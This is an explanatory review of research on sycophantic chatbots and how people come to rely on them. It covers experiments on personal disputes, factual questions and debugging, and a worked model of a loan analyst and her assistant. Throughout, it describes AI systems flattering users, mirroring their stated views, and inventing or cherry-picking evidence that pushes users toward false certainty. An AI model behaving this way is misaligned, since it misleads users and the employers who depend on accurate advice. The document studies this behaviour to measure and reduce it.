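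Three experiments with 2,405 participants then measured the effect on people. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined being at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. People who received support considered themselves 62% and 43% more in the right in the imagined disputes, and 25% more in the live chat. They were also 28%, 21% and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received support apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism.

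Participants also trusted the supportive AI more. In the first and third experiments, they rated its capability 6–8% higher and its integrity 6–9% higher, and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed human more, but the same reply changed their judgement about equally under either label. An employer therefore has little reason to assume that an assistant has only modest influence on staff because they report only modest trust in it.

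The main weakness is that the live chat compared a supportive chatbot with a critical one and had no neutral version. The preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* explains that this was partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The critical chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable, so the gap in trust could come from people warming to support, resenting condemnation, or both.

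In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot were asked to have 12 conversations about personal choices, many of them questionable, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. People usually preferred to take such questions to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one, a small effect. Users of the sycophantic chatbot also reported stronger intentions to act on its advice, although they were no more certain of their views than users of the neutral one.

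The reason seems to have been rapport, since feeling understood statistically accounted for 59% of the shift towards the chatbot. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say that its advice was the most useful. People who chose the challenging chatbot more often said its advice was objective.

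In the three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues reset the chatbot's history after every conversation. The chatbot couldn't learn about its user over time, so the trial largely isolates the user's side of the loop. The shift in preference appeared early and then persisted, as one would expect if agreement raises reliance to a new level and nothing on the model's side pushes it higher. However, users' sense of being understood kept growing, and it grew faster with the sycophantic chatbot. The trial doesn't show what would have happened if the chatbot had kept its memory, and it recorded neither accuracy nor switches.

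### When agreement lowers trust

In Carro's study, by contrast, participants relied less on a sycophantic chatbot than on an ordinary one. One hundred people answered three questions such as "In what month did Napoleon Bonaparte die?" They gave a first answer, consulted a chatbot and gave a final answer. Consulting the chatbot was compulsory for the first question and optional for the other two. Of the 50 people given ordinary ChatGPT, 47 used it and followed its answers throughout, compared with 29 of the 50 given the sycophantic version.

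Carro showed half of each group the correct answers as they went along, to find out whether people disliked the sycophancy or only the mistakes. Seeing the answers made little difference to behaviour in the sycophantic group, where 13 of those who saw them followed the chatbot throughout, compared with 16 of those who didn't. On the questionnaire, however, trust fell significantly only among people who saw the answers. Carro concludes that people distrust sycophancy whether or not they can check the chatbot's answers, but the participants' written comments support this better than their trust scores do.

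The experiment collected the data needed to count switches, but Carro reported only whether people used the chatbot and followed it. When a chatbot repeats a person's first answer, following it means keeping that answer. The drop from 47 to 29 therefore shows that fewer people kept consulting the chatbot and accepting its answers, but not how often the chatbot led them into a mistake they would otherwise have avoided. The chatbot's agreement was also greatly exaggerated, and many participants blamed the customised chatbot or the prompt they had to paste in. Carro excluded another 70 people, some because the chatbot had given accurate answers when it was supposed to agree.

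Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, found that agreeing with users can make a chatbot seem more or less authentic, depending on whether it also praises them. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot for about six minutes. The chatbot began with a balanced overview, then either stayed balanced or took the participant's side, and it either praised the participant or kept a neutral tone. When it praised participants, taking their side made it seem less authentic than staying balanced did (3.55 against 4.03 on a seven-point scale), but when its tone was neutral, taking their side made it seem more authentic (4.09 against 3.71).

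Sun and Wang link this to trust with a statistical analysis in which perceived authenticity accounts for part of the effect. Other parts ran in the opposite direction, as praise made the chatbot seem more like a social presence, which went with higher trust, and people felt less irritated and defensive when it took their side. So the result doesn't show that a flattering, agreeable chatbot always loses trust overall. Participants also perceived little difference in tone, rating the praising chatbot 4.97 for warmth and compliments and the neutral one 4.81. Still, Cheng and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their first experiment, where a warm, human-like style reduced the boost that agreement gave to ratings of the AI's integrity.

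The four experiments differ in ways that could explain much of the disagreement:

| Experiment | Task | Agreeable AI compared with | Could people see mistakes? | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Personal disputes | A critical AI | No | Trust, intention to return, judgement of own conduct |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Personal choices | Neutral and challenging AIs | Rarely | Preferred source of advice, feeling understood |
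| Carro | Factual questions | Ordinary ChatGPT | Half were shown the answers | Use and following, trust scale |
| Sun and Wang | Opinions on self-driving cars | A balanced AI | No right answer existed | Trust, perceived authenticity |

A chatbot that repeats a user's guess about the month of Napoleon's death is useless to them, even if the guess is right, because they wanted a fact. Someone describing a quarrel may want support as well as advice, and a chatbot that agrees with them can provide that support. The alternative to the sycophantic chatbot also matters. Carro's participants could compare it with the ordinary ChatGPT that many of them already knew, while in the live chat of Cheng and colleagues the alternative to support was condemnation.

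The analyst's work has features of each. Her question has a right answer, so she should value correction, as Carro's participants did. But she can't know the answer for two years, and her assistant agrees with her in the neutral prose of a credit memo. Sun and Wang's participants found agreement more authentic when it came in that neutral style. Her trust is therefore more likely to rise than the results on factual questions alone would suggest, though nobody has run the experiment on work like hers.

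### Whether users notice

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, by Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, collects the methods that Reddit users described for detecting sycophancy in chatbots. One person building a start-up submitted deliberately weak business ideas and found that ChatGPT approved them all. Others posed as someone else, gave the same prompt to a rival model, or noticed that the answer reversed when they reworded the question. Many became suspicious of openings such as "Absolutely phenomenal question".

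Stock praise is the easiest sign to spot, but looking for it would not have helped the analyst, whose assistant covered the supplier story in one sentence and did not compliment her. The other methods require time, knowledge or a second source. People who rely heavily on an assistant have usually cut back on these, so the problem is likely to become harder to detect as reliance grows.

The experiments suggest that many users don't notice when an AI tends to agree with them. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' work often called the supportive AI "objective", "fair" or "honest", and they mentioned objectivity about as often as people who had received criticism. In the second experiment, support also had more influence on people who saw its source as objective. Carro's participants did notice, but their chatbot agreed with everything. Of the 16 who followed it throughout without seeing the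 answers, 12 attributed its unreliability to its tendency to agree with them.

In the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), an article about Sun and Wang's experiment, Sun argues that subtle changes of opinion in a neutral tone are much harder to detect. The results fit this claim, but the experiment mainly measured how authentic the chatbot seemed, and people can notice a chatbot shifting toward their view and still consider it sincere. Overall, participants did rate the chatbot that took their side as more adaptable than the balanced one (4.58 versus 4.01).

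An employer could measure detection more directly by having staff read two memos on the same loan, one that the assistant wrote after seeing their opinion and one that it wrote without seeing it, and say which is which. Staff who can't tell them apart would be right about half the time. A good score would show that staff can spot mirroring when they look for it, but not that they look for it when they're busy. They also may not correct for a bias they spot, which is difficult even for an ideal user who tries to infer how biased the chatbot is.

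### The case against calibrating trust

All of these measures assume there is a right amount of reliance. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers apply this idea far beyond the problems it suits. They describe a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail, with a storm approaching, who consults an AI tool that correctly identifies the left path as shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker's trust matched the tool's accuracy about distance, but the decision went badly because distance was the wrong thing to ask about.

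Benk and Sokol draw on a distinction from decision theory. In a *small-world* problem, the options and possible outcomes are known, and more information can fill in any missing probabilities. In a *large-world* problem, some of the options, outcomes or goals are themselves unknown. They argue that calibrating trust to an AI's trustworthiness makes sense only in small worlds, because it requires a known right answer, a stable standard to judge the AI by and a fixed definition of the problem. In large worlds, they propose that people and AI systems work out the goals and alternatives together before anyone asks whether to accept a recommendation.

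The need for a known right answer is a serious problem for personal advice. Cheng and colleagues had to use the verdict of a Reddit forum to decide who was in the wrong, and another community might have judged differently. The problem is less serious for loans, since a loan is eventually repaid or not, and the bank can run the switching test on old files. The analyst learns the outcome late, which is a practical problem but doesn't make calibration meaningless.

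The objection about a stable standard applies most directly to feedback loops. If an assistant gradually changes what the analyst considers a sound company, she will judge its later advice by a standard it helped to set, and the advice will seem increasingly good to her. Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar change outside work. Users of the sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), apparently because they had begun to compare how well other people understood them with how well the chatbot did. The effect was small, but it shows that a person's standard can change within three weeks. The analyst would have a fixed standard if she judged the advice against an outcome that neither she nor the assistant can influence, or against her own verdicts from before she began using it.

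The hiker example is weaker than it first appears. Lee and See's account of trust includes *functional specificity*, which means trusting a system for some functions and not others. A hiker with well-calibrated trust would believe the tool about distance and look elsewhere for advice on storms. This answers the objection that calibration must reduce every decision to a single question of whether to trust. But calibrated trust wouldn't prompt the hiker to think of shelter in the first place, and here Benk and Sokol have a valid objection that better measures of trust can't answer. They offer no data, however, and their title overstates their position. In the text, they accept that trust remains relevant and object only to treating its calibration as a general-purpose goal.

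Their concern about a fixed definition of the problem exposes a gap in the switching test. By the fourth review, the analyst has stopped looking for news about suppliers. If the test gives her complete files, she may still switch sensibly on every disagreement and get an excellent score, because someone else has chosen what goes in the files. Part of the test should therefore give her only the company's name and access to the usual sources, and record which documents she opens and which she passes to the assistant. If she consulted ten sources for the first review and two for the fourth, her reliance has grown, but counting switches would not show it.

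## Working out when joint decisions get worse

The opinion-shift test estimates how strongly an assistant mirrors its user, and the switching test estimates how readily the user gives way when the assistant disagrees. An employer mostly wants to know whether the final decisions are right. For yes-or-no questions, such as whether a retailer will repay its loan, a short formula connects both estimates to the accuracy of those decisions. The values below are hypothetical and show how the parts interact.

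### A formula for joint accuracy

Suppose the analyst's first answer is right with probability *p*. When the assistant judges the accounts independently, it is right with probability *q*. With probability *m*, it instead mirrors her by repeating her answer. When its answer differs from hers, she switches to it with probability *r*, whether or not it is right.

For verdicts, *m* is the gap that the opinion-shift test measures, so a gap of 45 percentage points means an *m* of about 0.45.

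A mirrored answer leaves her first answer in place, so she is right with probability *p*. If the assistant answers independently and she switches in every disagreement, her accuracy moves from *p* to *q*. If she switches in only a fraction *r* of disagreements, it moves that fraction of the way. Independent answers arrive with probability 1 − *m*, so

joint accuracy = p + r(1 − m)(q − p)

With *p* = 0.70 and *q* = 0.80, an analyst who switches in 80% of disagreements reaches an accuracy of 0.78 if the assistant never mirrors, 0.73 if it mirrors 60% of the time and 0.70 if it always does. Mirroring removes the benefit of a better assistant, but the pair never does worse than the 0.70 she would reach alone. If mirroring had no other effect, a sycophantic assistant would waste the bank's money but would not make its decisions worse.

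### When effort slackens

That result depends on *p* staying at 0.70. Suppose instead that the analyst reads less carefully as she relies more, so that *p* = 0.70 − 0.15*r*. If she never switches, her first answer is still right 70% of the time. If she always switches, it is right only 55% of the time. Raising reliance and mirroring together then gives:

| Reliance (*r*) | Mirroring (*m*) | Accuracy of her first answer | Joint accuracy |
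|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.625 | 0.695 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.580 | 0.650 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.550 | 0.600 |

The pair is now worse than a careful analyst working alone, slightly in the top row and by 10 points in the bottom row. In the bottom row, it takes both slackening and mirroring to cause this. If she had slackened but the assistant had never mirrored her, she would have taken its independent answer every time and been right 80% of the time. If it had mirrored her but she had kept working carefully, the pair would have been right 72% of the time. The combination is worse because she now depends on the assistant to catch her mistakes, and it mostly repeats them.

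At *r* = 0.8, the pair does worse than the unaided analyst when 0.58 + 0.8 × (1 − *m*) × 0.22 is less than 0.70, which happens when *m* is above about 0.32.

The analyst would probably see this decline as an improvement, because until the loans come due she can see only how often she and the assistant agree. With *r* at 0.8, they agree on 55% of files if the assistant never mirrors her and their errors are independent (0.58 × 0.80 + 0.42 × 0.20). If it mirrors her 60% of the time, they agree on 82%, but the accuracy of its answers falls from 80% to 67% and joint accuracy falls from 76% to 65%.

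An accuracy of 67% is also below a threshold from older research on automation. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites evidence that an aid less than about 70–75% reliable can leave people worse off than no aid. But that research concerned aids that made their own mistakes. An assistant that repeats the user's mistakes is less likely to lead her away from a right answer or to correct a wrong one.

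In the table, *r* and *m* rise together by assumption. Whether each would increase the other depends on the loop gain, which this formula leaves out.

### How much people slacken

People can have good reasons to put in less effort when an AI helps. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) models workers who weigh the value of better output against the cost of effort. In the basic model, where the AI always works, more help reduces effort but not output. If the AI sometimes fails, making it better at the tasks it can do may lower average output, because people put in less effort and have less of their own work to fall back on when it fails. A mirrored answer is this kind of failure, since the assistant adds nothing on a file where the analyst was counting on it.

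Users describe a similar trade-off. People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adjusted their oversight of AI agents to the stakes, the time they had and their confidence in the AI. Several described skimming summaries or approving commands without examining them, and one said they might not realise they were doing it on a busy day.

Estimates of the drop in effort differ between experiments. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and varied the quality of the AI that advised them. Recruiters with the better AI assessed candidates less accurately. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, estimate that effort in that experiment fell by nearly 40%. In their own experiment, paid participants classified statements as true or false, with or without GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that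 the statement was true. Seeing it reduced effort by only 9–11%.

Agarwal and colleagues also come closest to testing the assumption that *p* falls. They estimated how accurate participants' own judgements were, setting aside what the AI had told them. Showing participants the AI's probabilities lowered that accuracy by 0.1 percentage points overall, which is indistinguishable from zero, but by 2.7 points on statements that the AI confidently rated as false. If full reliance lowered the analyst's accuracy by 1 point instead of 15, the assistant would have to mirror more than 91% of the time at *r* = 0.8 before the pair did worse than she would alone. If it lowered her accuracy by 5 points, the threshold would be 64%.

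Other work has found larger losses. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems with an AI to help, then took the AI away without warning. In their second and better-controlled experiment, with 585 participants, those who had used the AI solved 71% of the last three problems, while those who had never had it solved 77%. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, and those who said they had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%. The 12-point gap between those who asked for answers and the control group is close to the 15 points in the illustration, but people chose how to use the AI, and those who wanted answers may have cared less about the task. Participants' pay also didn't depend on getting the problems right.

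A third experiment shows how far accuracy can fall when an adviser with a good record makes a mistake. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The figures don't separate radiologists who barely looked from those who looked carefully and then deferred, so they combine the effects of a lower *p* and a higher *r*.

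A 15-point loss is therefore at the high end of what these experiments support. But the experiments all lasted a single session or not much longer, while the analyst has had a year to stop reading the supplier news. An employer who wants to know the loss among its own staff should have them judge some files without the assistant and compare their accuracy with what it was before they began using it.

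### Sycophancy with reliance unchanged

The formula also implies that if mirroring rises, decisions can get worse even when reliance stays the same. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) reports something close to this. In the study, 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning each tried to debug two short programs, one with a sycophantic chatbot and one with a less sycophantic one. Each program contained four planted errors, such as badly unbalanced training data. Participants wrote down what they thought was wrong and then had 10–15 minutes with the chatbot. The researchers encouraged them to begin by telling it their hypotheses.

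Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received a separate model's assessment of which misconceptions the user seemed to hold. One had instructions to be sycophantic. The other had no extra instructions and tended to correct the misconceptions.

Bo and colleagues scored the repaired programs from 0% (the faulty original) to 100% (every fix made). Participants averaged 49% with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one, a score statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. They relied on the two chatbots, and brought misconceptions to them, about equally often. But with the sycophantic chatbot, they spent significantly more of their time acting on advice that confirmed a mistake. An employer who tracked only how often staff followed the chatbot would have seen no difference between the two.

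Participants rated the chatbots as about equally helpful and reliable, and 17 of the 24 described no difference related to sycophancy. Some noticed that one chatbot was less useful but blamed their own questions.

The yes-or-no formula leaves out the time users can lose when an assistant builds on their mistake. One participant asked the sycophantic chatbot a question based on a misconception, received irrelevant code that appeared to confirm it, and spent several turns trying to make the code run. A mirrored answer to a yes-or-no question only repeats the user's mistake, but in open-ended work the assistant can build on it and delay the user in finding the real problem.

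The size of the gap is uncertain. An ordinary chatbot doesn't receive a list of its user's misconceptions, so the corrective one was probably more helpful than most products. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that their design may exaggerate the effect. No participant debugged a program without a chatbot, so the experiment can't show that the sycophantic chatbot was worse than having none. Correction also doesn't always work. Another participant dismissed the corrective chatbot's accurate warning about overfitting and later rated the chatbot unreliable because of it.

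### Counting the same evidence twice

In the formula, a mirrored answer doesn't change what the analyst decides, but it can change how sure she is. Suppose she is 70% confident that a company is sound, which is odds of 7 to 3. If she treats the assistant's agreement as a second opinion of equal quality, the odds become 49 to 9, or 84%. But the assistant has only repeated her view, so she is still right 70% of the time. Her mistake, treating overlapping evidence as independent, is called *correlation neglect*. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* reports a similar rise in unwarranted confidence in a rule-discovery experiment.

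*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, November 2026) works out when correlation neglect also leads to worse decisions. The AI in the model has seen some of the same evidence as the person, but it doesn't mirror her. The *overlap* λ is the share of the AI's evidence that she already has, and *trust* β is how much weight she gives the AI compared with someone who weighs it properly. If she ignores the overlap completely, a weak enough AI will make her less accurate than she would be alone whenever λ > 1 − β/2. With β = 1, this condition holds when she already has more than half of the AI's evidence.

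Suppose the analyst has ten equally informative pieces of evidence, which together make her right 70% of the time. The assistant has only three of those ten. She gives its view full weight and so counts those three twice. The signal in her evidence grows from 10 units to 13, but the noise grows faster, from √10 to √(3 × 4 + 7) = √19. The ratio of signal to noise drops from 3.16 to 2.98, which lowers her accuracy from 70% to 69%.

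An assistant with only one of her ten pieces of evidence would have done less harm, so a more capable AI can make the pair less accurate. The harm shrinks again as the assistant sees more of her evidence. Once it has all ten pieces, she counts everything twice and is back at 70%. If the assistant also had enough evidence of its own, the pair would do better than she does alone. With still more, the AI alone would do better than the pair, because her double-counting would do more harm than her own evidence did good.

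The loss in this example is small, and with β = 1 a person who is right 70% of the time never loses more than about one percentage point this way. Double-counting alone is therefore unlikely to explain a large fall in joint accuracy. Its effect on confidence may matter more, because an analyst who is 84% sure has less reason to look for news about suppliers.

### Too much reliance or too little

Kong and colleagues found that people relied on AI too little, although the illustration could suggest that they generally rely on it too much. The researchers used ChatBench, a dataset of online workers who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with an AI. In the 2,199 pairs of answers that Kong and colleagues analysed, AI help raised accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4%, but workers gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight that an ideal reasoner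 would have.

With GPT-4o, workers reached 85.1% accuracy, while the model alone scored 88.4%. When workers and the model disagreed, the workers chose its answer 70% of the time. A simulated rule that picked whichever answer was more likely to be right chose the model's answer in 92% of disagreements and reached 87.7%. With the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, a similar rule scored 1.4 points lower than the workers, apparently because they could read the model's reasoning, which the rule had no access to.

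These figures also allow a rough check of the joint-accuracy formula. With *p* = 0.612 (the average for both groups of workers), *q* = 0.884, *r* = 0.70 and no mirroring, the formula predicts that workers with GPT-4o would be right about 80% of the time. They did about five points better, which suggests that they switched more readily when the model was right than when it was wrong. The formula assumes that people switch equally often in both cases, which was too pessimistic here.

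Agarwal and colleagues also found that people gave the AI too little weight, but they attribute this mainly to people's overconfidence in their own judgement. Participants responded to the AI's probabilities roughly as they should have. Correcting their overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with only 0.1 for correcting their neglect of the AI. People can therefore rely too little on an AI without distrusting it, and telling them that it is accurate may not help much if they think they are more accurate. Professionals may differ, since an earlier study by Agarwal and others found that radiologists discounted the AI but weren't overconfident.

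Other experiments show people deferring too easily. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) describes work by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, who gave people reasoning problems with tempting wrong answers. Some could consult a chatbot that they had secretly programmed to be either right or confidently wrong. Compared with people who had no chatbot, those who consulted it were 25 percentage points more accurate when it was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Immediate feedback and rewards for accuracy made people much more likely to override its mistakes.

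The results are compatible, because the same person can reject many good answers and accept many bad ones. They do rule out a general assumption that people rely on AI too much. They also provide little evidence about mirroring, because ChatBench workers had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. The evidence behind the two answers overlapped by only an estimated 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. When an assistant repeats its user's view, the overlap is almost complete, and giving the assistant's answer less weight would protect the user.

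### What it takes to beat both partners

If the analyst switches equally often whether the assistant is right or wrong, joint accuracy always lies somewhere between *p* and *q*. The pair can then never achieve synergy. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, a paper from October 2026, prove what synergy requires. Assume that when the person and the AI agree, their shared answer stands. The pair then beats both partners if, and only if, two conditions hold:

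- *Algorithmic correction*: when the final decision sides with the AI against the person, the AI is right more often than wrong. This makes the pair better than the person alone.
- *Human correction*: when the final decision sides with the person against the AI, the person is right more often than wrong. This makes the pair better than the AI alone.

On 100 old loan files, the analyst scored 70 alone and the assistant scored 85. When she made 20 correct switches and 1 incorrect one, she was right in 9 of the other 14 disagreements, where she kept her own answer. Both conditions of the switching test held, and the pair scored 89, higher than either alone. When she switched at the same rate whether the assistant was right or wrong, she made 15 correct switches and 6 incorrect ones, which still improved on her own score. But she was right on only 4 of the 14 files where she kept her answer,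 so human correction failed and the pair scored 79, below the assistant.

Campagner and colleagues applied the conditions to seven studies of clinicians who made a diagnosis, saw an AI's diagnosis, and then made a final decision. They found synergy in three studies. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians and human correction failed. They call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

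Their own counts show that clinicians in all four studies without synergy rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. In a study of knee scans, radiologists disagreed with the AI 507 times and switched to its answer in only 67 of those cases. They wrongly kept their own diagnosis 238 times and wrongly gave it up 21 times. Like the ChatBench workers, the clinicians mostly relied on the AI too little, and more vigilance towards it wouldn't have fixed that.

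To meet both conditions, people have to tell good advice from bad, which depends partly on how hard the advice is to check. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that AI hints helped when they made checking easier, for instance by narrowing a long text to one claim. They failed when checking a hint took more effort than the person had put into the original answer. The analyst can check a quoted ratio against the accounts in a minute, but she has nothing to check if the draft leaves out the supplier story.

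Mirroring can destroy synergy even for someone who judges advice well. Suppose the analyst doesn't slacken and switches in 80% of the disagreements where the assistant is right but only 30% of those where it is wrong. With *p* = 0.70, *q* = 0.80 and independent errors, only the assistant is right on 24% of files and only she is right on 14%. Without mirroring, the pair is right 85% of the time:

0.70 + 0.8 × 0.24 − 0.3 × 0.14 = 0.85

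If the assistant mirrors her 60% of the time, she gets only 40% of that 15-point gain, and the pair's accuracy drops to 76%. The pair is now less accurate than the assistant would be alone, but the bank could easily miss this. If the bank scored the assistant on the answers it gave her, most of which were copies of her own, it would measure the assistant's accuracy at 74% and conclude that the pair had achieved synergy.

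## Modelling a rational user with an agreeable chatbot

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Kartik Chandra and colleagues simulated a chatbot user who never makes an error of logic, and found that she could still become almost certain of something false. An analyst who counts her assistant's repetition of her view as a second opinion is making a mistake in reasoning, but the simulated user's only mistake was to assume that the chatbot chose its evidence without regard to her opinion.

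### Updating a belief

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to change a belief when new evidence arrives. It is simplest with odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true) / (chance of the evidence if it is false)

The simulated user is unsure about one yes-or-no question. Chandra and colleagues use the example of whether vaccines are safe, but the model also fits the analyst's loan. Suppose the retailer is going to default, though nobody knows it yet, and the analyst initially puts the chance of default at 50%. Each piece of evidence is either good news or bad news. In the model, evidence is good news with probability 3/5 if the company is sound and 2/5 if it is failing, and the analyst knows both probabilities.

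One piece of good news multiplies the odds that the company is sound by (3/5) / (2/5) = 1.5. Odds of 1 to 1 become 1.5 to 1, so her belief rises from 50% to 60%. A second piece raises the odds to 2.25 to 1 and her belief to 69%. Bad news divides the odds by 1.5, so one piece of bad news cancels one piece of good news. To become 99% sure that the company is sound, she needs odds of 99 to 1, so she must hear 12 more pieces of good news than bad (1.5¹² is about 130).

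### One round of conversation

Each round has four steps:

1. The analyst states a view, picked at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 60% sure that the company is sound, she says "sound" 60% of the time and "failing" 40% of the time.
2. The assistant privately draws two pieces of evidence, such as a sales figure and a story about suppliers.
3. The assistant replies with a claim about one of them. With probability 1 − π, it is impartial: it picks one at random and reports it truthfully. With probability π, it makes whichever claim would most increase her confidence in the view she has just stated, whether or not the claim is true.
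4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the assistant was impartial.

In the model, π measures how much the assistant mirrors the user. Suppose a company's sales are up, its suppliers are demanding cash, and an analyst says the company is sound. An impartial assistant is equally likely to mention either fact. A mirroring assistant reports the sales or invents good news about the suppliers. If she had said the company was failing, it would have reported the suppliers' demands or invented a fall in sales. It isn't trying to convince her of either answer, so any lasting drift in her beliefs comes from the exchange itself.

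A value of π = 0.5 shows how the drift begins. While she is undecided, half of the mirrored replies are good news, as are two-fifths of the impartial ones, so the chance that the next reply is good news is

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.45

The replies lean slightly towards the truth. But if a lucky run of good news makes her 90% sure that the company is sound, she will say so 90% of the time, and the chance becomes

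0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65

Most replies now support her false belief, and she treats every one as fresh evidence.

### How often the user ends up certain and wrong

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 values of π, from 0 to 1. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if the user ever became at least 99% sure of the false answer. These spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot, occurring when the evidence pointed the wrong way by chance. They were already significantly more common at π = 0.1, and occurred in half of all conversations at π = 1.

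Users' beliefs also split, with some users quickly becoming sure of the truth and others just as sure of the opposite. At π = 1, the replies depend only on what the user says and carry no information about the company, so she is as likely to become certain of the wrong answer as the right one. In the model, she ends up certain of the first view she states about three-quarters of the time.

The settings were arbitrary, but varying them barely changed the pattern. Starting the user closer to the truth or requiring more than 99% certainty lowered the rates at every level of mirroring. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, repeated the simulation with 50 rounds and found that users were certain and wrong in 44.5% of conversations at π = 0.8 and 50.6% at π = 1.

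A chatbot that invents evidence could mislead people even if it ignored their opinions. To separate this effect from that of mirroring, Chandra and colleagues simulated a control bot that made random claims whenever the other bot would have mirrored the user's opinion. At π = 0.5, the control bot gives good news in 45% of replies, the same as the mirroring bot gives an undecided user. The control bot's rate stays at 45% when she becomes 90% sure, because her opinion doesn't affect its replies, so a mistaken belief doesn't attract more support. The control bot still made some users certain of a falsehood, but the mirroring bot did so significantly more often at every value of π above 0.

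### Misleading with true statements

An obvious remedy is to stop the chatbot inventing things. Chandra and colleagues simulated a bot that could report only true evidence but could choose which of its two pieces to report. It represents a chatbot that looks up and cites real sources but is still rewarded in training for pleasing users. One might expect a user who hears 100 true facts to reach the truth.

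She may not, because the assistant can usually find a fact that suits her. The retailer is failing, so each piece of evidence is bad news with probability 3/5. If the analyst says "sound", the assistant can support her unless both pieces are bad, which gives it suitable good news 64% of the time:

1 − (3/5)² = 0.64

An impartial assistant would give her good news only 40% of the time. If she says "failing", the mirroring assistant gives her bad news 84% of the time. While she is undecided, the two effects cancel out and 40% of its replies are good news, the same as an impartial assistant's. Once she is 90% sure that the company is sound, this rises to 59%. A truthful assistant that mirrors is therefore unlikely to start a false belief, but it can keep one going.

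In the simulations, fewer users reached false certainty with this bot than with the one that could invent evidence. The rate still rose with π, and was significantly above the impartial baseline even at π = 0.1. The table below gives the chance that a trusting user ever becomes 99% sure of the false answer. These chances are calculated from the model's rules with no limit on the number of rounds, so they are higher than the rates over 100 rounds. With an impartial assistant, the chance is 0.8%.

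| When the assistant isn't impartial, it | π = 0.1 | π = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrors, inventing evidence if necessary | 3.3% | 31% |
| Mirrors, using only true evidence | 1.3% | 6% |
| Makes random claims | 1.3% | 9% |

A truthful chatbot removes most of the danger in this model, but the rest is hard to catch by checking facts. The analyst compared her first draft with the accounts and found no mistakes, yet she learned nothing from this about how the assistant had decided to give the supplier story one sentence.

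### A user who suspects the assistant

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be mirroring her. She knows exactly how the mirroring works but not how often it happens. She first treats every value of π as equally likely, then updates her beliefs about both the company and π after each reply. The model represents her trust through her estimate of π. The lower the estimate, the more dependable she thinks the assistant is and the more weight she gives its replies.

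Suppose the user is sure that the assistant mirrors her view half the time (π = 0.5) and that it may invent evidence. She says "sound" and it agrees. It would agree 80% of the time if the company were sound (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) and 70% of the time if it were failing (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4). The odds that the company is sound therefore rise by a factor of only 0.8 / 0.7 = 1.14, which raises her confidence from 50% to 53%, where a trusting user's would have risen to 60%. If the assistant disagrees, she knows the reply was impartial, because a mirrored reply never contradicts her. She gives it full weight, as a trusting user would, and her confidence drops to 40%.

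Heavy mirroring is easy for her to detect. When π is 0.9 and she keeps saying "sound", the assistant agrees 96% of the time if the company is sound and 94% if it is failing. An impartial assistant would agree only 60% and 40% of the time, respectively. She soon realises that the assistant is mirroring her and that its agreement is almost no evidence about the company. She stays near 50%, so she is not misled, but she learns very little.

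Moderate mirroring is harder to recognise. Suppose the assistant agrees with "sound" 60% of the time. An impartial assistant would do that if the company were sound. An assistant with π = 1/3 would also do it if the company were failing:

1/3 + 2/3 × 2/5 = 0.6

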